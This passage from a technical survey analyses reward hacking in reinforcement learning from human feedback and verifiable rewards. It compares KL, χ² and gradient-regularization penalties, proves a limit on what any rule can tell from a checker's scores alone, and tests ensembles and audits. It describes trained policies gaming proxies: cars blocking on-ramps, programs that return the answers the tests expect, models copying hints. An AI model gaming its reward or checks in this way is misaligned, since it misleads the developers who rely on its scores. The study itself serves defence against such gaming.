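The correlation is hard to establish if errors can be rare and very large. Suppose the proxy and true rewards each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation κ is 0.9. Then add an error of 1,000 to the proxy reward for one response in a million, chosen regardless of true reward. This adds about 1 to the proxy's variance and lowers κ to 0.64. People grading 1,000 responses from π0 would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none of the errors, in which case they would overestimate κ and set the penalty too low.

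### Constraining the states an agent reaches

When an agent acts over many steps, its reward depends on both the states it reaches and the actions it takes in them. *Correlated Proxies* therefore uses the χ² divergence between the policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps given less weight.

A small change in actions can greatly change the share of discounted time an agent spends in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a state it can leave but never return to, and each step counts 0.1% less than the one before. The reference policy leaves with probability 0.1% per step, and a new policy leaves with probability 0.2%. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.0004 nats per step, but the share of discounted time spent in the first state falls from about one half to one third. If the true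 reward is 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the proxy reward is the opposite, the discounted average true reward falls from about 0 to −1/3 while the proxy average rises from about 0 to 1/3.

Laidlaw and colleagues add two more states, in which the rewards agree, to give the proxy a positive correlation overall. They use this construction to prove that no penalty based on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee improvement in every environment. The result holds for any increasing function of KL, χ² or any similar divergence. The proof depends on averaging the divergence over steps. The total KL over an episode would be 0.13 nats here, and limiting the total does limit how much the occupancy measure can change.

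Laidlaw and colleagues show that for a language model that gives a single response, the divergence between response distributions equals the divergence between occupancy measures. They show that for KL this also holds when each token counts as a separate action. They expect the distinction between the two divergences to matter for models that use tools or hold conversations over several turns.

Their experiments used four simulated control tasks and one language model, each with a proxy that correlated with the true reward under π0. In the traffic task, a few automated cars drove among human drivers. The true reward increased as total commuting time fell, and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true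 reward over five runs for each kind of penalty at its best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
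| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as actions |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Every run without a penalty ended far below the reference policy, and every penalty prevented most of the damage. Including states in the penalty made a large difference for glucose control, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The choice between KL and χ² usually mattered less. For the language model, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, but this is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, and the "true reward" was a larger reward model. These results support using a penalty, but they are weak evidence that RLHF on single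 responses needs χ².

The table also shows that in the pandemic task, the χ² constraint on states and actions achieved only 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients by true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. The theorem assumes the exact χ², but they estimated it by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. That estimate is likely to be least accurate in states that π0 almost never visits.

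### χ² regularization for preference data

A χ² penalty can also replace the KL penalty when the proxy comes from a limited set of comparisons. A moderate β was safe in the earlier example from Huang and colleagues, where the reward model favored the wrong one of two rare responses. They then add a second, equally common prompt on which a moderate β regularizes too strongly, so that KL regularization fails at every β.

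On the added prompt, π0 gives a slightly better response half the time. That response's advantage is ln 2/(2·ln n), or 0.038 for n = 10,000 comparisons. If β is at least 1/(2·ln n), the optimal policy gives the better response at most two thirds of the time. If β is smaller, the wrongly favored rare response becomes the most likely response on the first prompt. A policy that always gives the safe response on the first prompt and the better one on the second would avoid both losses with a density ratio of only 2.

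The two failures differ greatly in size. With a small β, the KL-regularized policy falls short of this simple alternative by at least 0.06. With a large β, the guaranteed shortfall is only about 0.006 at n = 10,000, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, so halving it would take 100 million comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that KL regularization learns very slowly in such cases, but their proof doesn't imply that a well-chosen β always leads to severe reward hacking.

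Their remedy, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method. At the KL-regularized optimum, a response's reward equals β·ln w plus a constant for the prompt, so DPO substitutes β·ln w for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. χPO substitutes β·(w + ln w) instead, which corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of KL and half of χ². The logarithm remains because it keeps every response's probability above zero, which the substitution requires.

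The extra term caps the density ratio w at 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. Since w averages to 1 under π0, some response has a density ratio of at most 1, and for that response w + ln w is at most 1. For every other response, w + ln w is then at most 1 + R/β, so w cannot exceed 1 + R/β either. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11, whereas KL regularization allows a ratio of about 22,000. In the threshold example, S would account for 0.0013% of responses at β = 0.1 instead of 77%. It would account for half only at a β of about three millionths.

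At a given β, the new penalty also allows less improvement. In the first example with two responses, KL regularization at β = 0.455 raised the probability of the better response from 10% to 50%. The new penalty raises it to only 22% at the same β. Lowering β to 0.15 brings it back to 50%, and the cap is still only 7.6.

For this algorithm, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee on true reward. Take any comparison policy π_c, and let χ²_c be its divergence from π0. With high probability, and with β chosen to suit π_c,

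E_πc[r*] − E_π[r*] ≤ A·√( (1 + χ²_c)/n ),

where A depends on the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. The χ² in this bound belongs to the comparison policy. In analyses of unmodified DPO, the corresponding term is that of the worst policy that training could select. Setting π_c = π0 gives a loss guarantee that tightens as comparisons accumulate, and other choices of π_c give a form of regret guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary RLHF with a separate reward model and a χ² penalty.

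The guarantee assumes that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, π0 generated the compared responses, the prompts stay the same, the candidate policies include the regularized optimum, and the implied rewards are bounded. If χ²_c is unknown, a fixed β gives a bound proportional to (1 + χ²_c)/√n, which is worse when the comparison policy is far from π0.

The constant A makes the bound useless at realistic sample sizes. It grows with exp(2R), where R is the range of rewards in the units of the Bradley–Terry model. If labelers prefer the best response to the worst 99% of the time, R is at least ln 99, so exp(2R) is at least about 9,800. The bound would then need on the order of 100 million comparisons to exclude anything, before accounting for the number of candidate policies.

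The Bradley–Terry assumption is also essential. Labelers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no single score represents their preferences. For general preferences like these, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee that depends only on how well π0 covers one good policy. In their construction, the error remains at least 1/8 no matter how many comparisons people provide.

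Experiments on the Reddit summarization task compared χPO with DPO, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8% after one pass through the data, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO's win rate was 48.0% and DPO's was 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO won about half its comparisons throughout, while DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four.

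χPO was therefore far less sensitive to a poor choice of β or too much training, although it also lost quality by the fourth pass at β = 0.05. At the same β, it stayed much closer to π0 in KL, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty instead of a better kind of penalty. At the best settings the researchers tried, there was little difference between the two.

### Steering training towards flat maxima

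*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the constraint on distance from π0 with a penalty on the squared size of the training gradient. This favors flat maxima, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly change the expected proxy reward. The method computes the penalty's effect from the difference between the gradient at the current parameters and the gradient after a small step along it.

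The case for flatness assumes that true reward changes gradually between similar responses. If the proxy changes sharply between them, it must be wrong about at least one. Suppose the true reward of two similar responses differs by at most a, and call a pair sharp if their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than a. The researchers prove that the reward model's average loss on comparisons exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

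2·(σ(K) − σ(a))² · P(sharp pair),

where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry loss and P is the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form a sharp pair. With a = 0.1, K = 2 and a 10% chance of a sharp pair, the excess is at least 0.025. They also show that a flat maximum limits the probability of sharp pairs, but only for a policy that produces continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and for a proxy that varies smoothly. Text does not meet these conditions.

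Even where the assumptions hold, this method does not guarantee against reward hacking. Sharpness implies error, but without sharp pairs the lower bound on the error is zero, so the error can still be large. The method also sets no limit on density ratios or KL, so none of the earlier loss bounds applies unless a developer measures the drift separately.

Gradient regularization did better in experiments than the theory would suggest. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes against learned reward models. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preferences, judged the results. With gradient regularization, the smallest, middle and largest models won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons with reference responses. With a tuned KL penalty, they won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%.

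The difference was larger on school mathematics problems when another language model judged the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% after training without regularization, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. So the KL penalty prevented reward hacking in this experiment, but it also held back learning. With a rule-based reward, where there was less to exploit, the three methods ended between 72% and 76%.

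Gradient regularization adds little computation. In one set of experiments, it raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The strength of the penalty still needs tuning against some measure of success, as with the KL penalty.

The main danger is that the proxy reward has a flat maximum in the wrong place. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers in general, many similar answers share the error and the proxy reward hardly changes between them. The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularization could then encourage reward hacking, and that monitoring the gradient's size would be falsely reassuring. They did not encounter this in their experiments.

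## Can any constraint give a guarantee without new information about the true reward?

The guarantees for density-ratio caps and χ² penalties relied on facts about the true reward, such as a positive correlation with the proxy under the reference policy π0, or how little harm π0 does. No constraint can replace such facts. A policy that gains true reward relative to π0 would lose as much if the true reward had the opposite sign, so any guarantee of improvement has to rule that case out. Bounding the loss requires knowing only the range of the true reward, as shown earlier, but the bound is weak because even a density-ratio cap of 100 lets training move 99% of the probability.

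A reversed true reward is an extreme case, but in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya and colleagues prove a related limit for a much better proxy.

### Swapping correct answers and hacks

Moya and colleagues study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a program, replaces the reward model. As in the multiplication experiment, the checker scores each response 0 or 1 and accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, so the proxy differs from it only on hacks.

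Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of program, A and B. One solves the problem, and the other is a hack that only returns the answers the tests expect. The initial policy writes A 30% of the time, B 30% of the time, and programs that fail the tests the rest of the time. We train it twice with the same random choices, once in a world where A solves the problem and once in a world where B does. Both runs start from the same model, draw the same prompt, sample the same response and get the same score, so they make the same update. The same is true of every later step, so the two training records are identical, even if they include every parameter, probability and gradient.

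If training moves A to 35% and B to 20%, it reduces hacks in the first world and correct answers in the second. To guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, a training rule would have to lower B without lowering A in the first world, and lower A without lowering B in the second. No rule that uses only the record can do both, because it makes the same update in both worlds. Adding randomness doesn't help, because random choices carry no information about which program is correct.

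The same argument limits monitoring. A monitor that reads only the record raises an alarm equally often whether some accepted responses are hacks or all are correct. If it labels a particular accepted response as correct or a hack, its error probabilities in the two swapped worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

### Why a KL penalty doesn't help

KL divergence depends only on the trained policy and π0, which are the same in both worlds. A KL penalty therefore changes the update in the same way in both, and the argument still applies. The argument also applies to χ² penalties, density-ratio caps and gradient regularization, as long as the developer sets them without using correctness labels.

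Moya and colleagues tested gradient regularization in a small simulation where they could calculate every probability exactly. They measured how often an update reduced hacks without reducing correct answers, first under one labeling and then with the labels swapped. No update succeeded under both labelings. Without regularization, updates never succeeded under the first labeling and always succeeded under the swapped one. With the strongest regularization, they succeeded less than 25% of the time under the first labeling and never under the swapped one.

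A KL penalty still limits how much the hack probability can change. If training starts at π0 and never lowers the penalized objective, the KL is at most the share of responses that the checker initially rejects, divided by β. With 30% rejected and β = 1, the KL is at most 0.3 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the hack probability can change by at most 0.39. This bound is compatible with the impossibility result because it limits the size of the change but not its direction. It guarantees few hacks only if π0 rarely produces them and the KL is small.

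The penalty can even undo progress. Suppose the checker accepts all responses, and the current policy favors correct ones more than π0 does. Every response then gets the same reward, so only the penalty changes the policy. It pulls the policy back towards π0, which makes hacks more common.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

The result rules out a uniform guarantee, one that holds for every labeling consistent with the checker, but a method can still work on a particular task. Someone reading a program that only lists the expected test answers can tell that it doesn't solve the problem, but this takes knowledge of the task that the checker's scores don't contain. Such knowledge can exclude one of the two swapped labelings, which removes the obstacle, but a developer would still have to show that training uses that knowledge.

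The result also doesn't rule out a guarantee against losing correct answers. As shown earlier, with this kind of checker, the exact KL-regularized optimum never makes correct answers less common, although it makes hacks more common by the same factor as correct answers.

Actual training may not preserve those proportions. Moya and colleagues consider a single prompt with one correct response, one hack and one rejected response. Under exact gradient ascent on the checker's score, the probability of the more common accepted response grows faster. In simulations where many responses shared parameters, the probability of a correct answer rose throughout training when 10% of the accepted responses were initially hacks. It rose and then fell when 30% were hacks, and fell throughout when 50% were.

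### Averaging several reward models

A developer without new labels might train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that their errors cancel. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this works if the reward models are independent of one another, their scores and the true reward are bounded, and, for every response, the average score over all possible training runs equals the true reward.

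Independent errors with an average of zero tend to cancel. If each reward model has a root-mean-square error of s under π0, the average of n models has an error of s/√n. The earlier bound on the cost of using a proxy then gives

expected shortfall ≤ (W/β) · SD_π0(r*) · s/√n,

where the shortfall is the difference in true reward between the policy trained on the average score and the one trained on r* at the same β, and W is the ceiling on density ratios. The shortfall therefore goes to zero as n grows, but the constant can be enormous. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of r* is 0.5, and s is 0.1. To bring the bound down to 0.1 takes two reward models at β = 1 and about 12 billion at β = 0.1.

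The condition on the average score is also a strong assumption about the true reward. If labelers prefer longer answers regardless of quality, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to overrate length. If each of n models has error b + v, where b is common to all the models and v is independent across models with an average of zero, the mean squared error of the averaged score is the mean of b² plus the mean of v² divided by n. Adding models shrinks only the second term. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

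Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured both kinds of error. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. These had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, on both summarization and dialogue.

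These differences are the kind of error that averaging reduces. At the largest reward model size, summaries that a single model selected by best-of-n beat ordinary samples 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

Other errors survived because all the models shared them. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data were lists. After RLHF, roughly half of the responses were lists, both for the policy trained on the models' average score and for those trained on three of the five models. If π0 also gave lists 8% of the time, this change alone would require only 0.61 nats of KL. Summaries from policies trained on human preferences doubled in length, while those from policies trained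 for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues used automatic judges, so they didn't measure how much people disliked these changes. But the shared shift shows why disagreement between reward models is an unreliable warning. The researchers also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their average, which penalizes only responses the models disagree on. They suggest that optimization can move a policy to responses far from the training data, where all the reward models make the same mistake.

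### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues instead add information through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted response is correct. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and let h be the gradient of the hack probability. Ordinary training follows g. Subtracting a multiple of h from g would discourage hacks, but it could also make correct responses less common, because they depend on many of the same parameters.

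Their correction therefore removes the part of h that points along g. Call the remainder h⊥. Training then follows

g − λ·h⊥,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so whatever the correction takes from the growth of hacks, it adds to the growth of correct answers. If λ·|h⊥|² is greater than g·h, hacks become less common and correct answers more common.

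This guarantee assumes that a fixed set of audits covers every hack the policy gives nonzero probability during training. A language model gives some probability to every permitted string, so in practice no audit set could literally meet this condition. Moya and colleagues point out that partial coverage can be enough if the audited hacks have a gradient similar to that of the unaudited ones.

Random audits of the current policy's responses avoid the need for a fixed set. Each accepted response must have a known, positive chance of being audited. Dividing each audited hack's contribution by that chance then gives an estimate of h that is correct on average, but a single batch can give a poor estimate, especially when audits are rare.

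They tested the correction on a 500-million-parameter language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint whose last pair was correct but whose other digits contained an error, so copying it was a hack. Reinforcement learning lasted 20 rounds with 16 responses each and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

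| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No correction | none | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without removing the part along g | all | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

Runs that audited a quarter of accepted responses used only 72 audits on average. Removing the part of h along g made the model improve sooner but didn't raise its final accuracy, so most of the benefit came from the correctness labels.

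This was an easy case for audits. Before reinforcement learning began, hacks made up 39% of responses in one set of runs and 49% in a second, so even sparse audits would usually find one in the first round. The audit labels were also always correct. The experiment doesn't show how well the correction would work on a hack that is rare at first.

### How many audits it takes to find a rare hack

If a hack occurs with probability q, the chance that n random audits all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table shows how many audits give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It also shows the smallest KL at which a policy could have raised the hack's probability from 10⁻⁶ under π0 to q.

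| Probability of the hack | Smallest KL (nats) | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (π0) | 0 | 3.0 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0004 | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 299 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 29 |

Auditing π0 is an impractical way to find a hack this rare, but 29 audits are usually enough once training has raised its frequency to 10%. The KL value is of little use for detecting the hack, since 1.06 nats is well within the range that RLHF runs commonly reach.

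Proxy scores can reduce the number of responses people need to audit. If the reward model scores the hack above everything else, a developer can generate three million responses from π0 and have people read only the few with the highest scores. This reduces the labeling but not the computation. The method fails if a checker gives every accepted response a score of 1, or if many good responses score as highly as the hack.

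### Labels on the trained policy's own responses

Fresh preference labels help for the same reason as late audits. In the 2026 bound by Tang and colleagues, the reward error in deployment can be up to √(1 + χ²) times the error on the labeled data. If people label the trained policy's own responses to deployment prompts, the labeled data match deployment and this factor is 1. In the threshold example at β = 0.1, the factor was 766 when people labeled only π0's responses.

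A developer can keep the old labels too. If a fraction *a* of the labeled responses comes from the trained policy, no response is more than 1/*a* times as common under that policy as in the labeled data. With an equal mixture of old and new labels, the reward model's root-mean-square error can grow by at most a factor of √2 between the labeled data and the policy's responses. The reward model still has to fit the new labels well, and the comparisons have to pair the overrated kind of response with other kinds, as in the earlier search tool example.

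The factor of 1 applies only to the policy that produced the labeled responses. Training on the corrected reward moves the policy again, possibly towards a different error, so the developer needs both fresh labels and a limit on how far the policy moves each round. Suppose no response can more than double in probability per round, and people check 1,000 responses from each policy, starting with π0. If a hack starts with probability 10⁻⁶, they have at least a 98% chance of having seen it by the time they finish checking a policy that produces it 0.2% of the time. The hack could reach that rate in 11 rounds, which would mean 12,000 checks in total. If the limit were instead 1 nat of KL per round, the hack could reach 9.5% in the first round, before anyone had checked a trained policy.

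People can also test the finished policy directly. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and people grade 300 random responses from π0 and 300 from the trained policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the actual loss exceeds the measured loss by at most 0.1. This holds at any KL, even where Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. But the grades have to measure what people want. The labelers who favored copied summaries in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues would probably have made the same mistake when grading the finished model.
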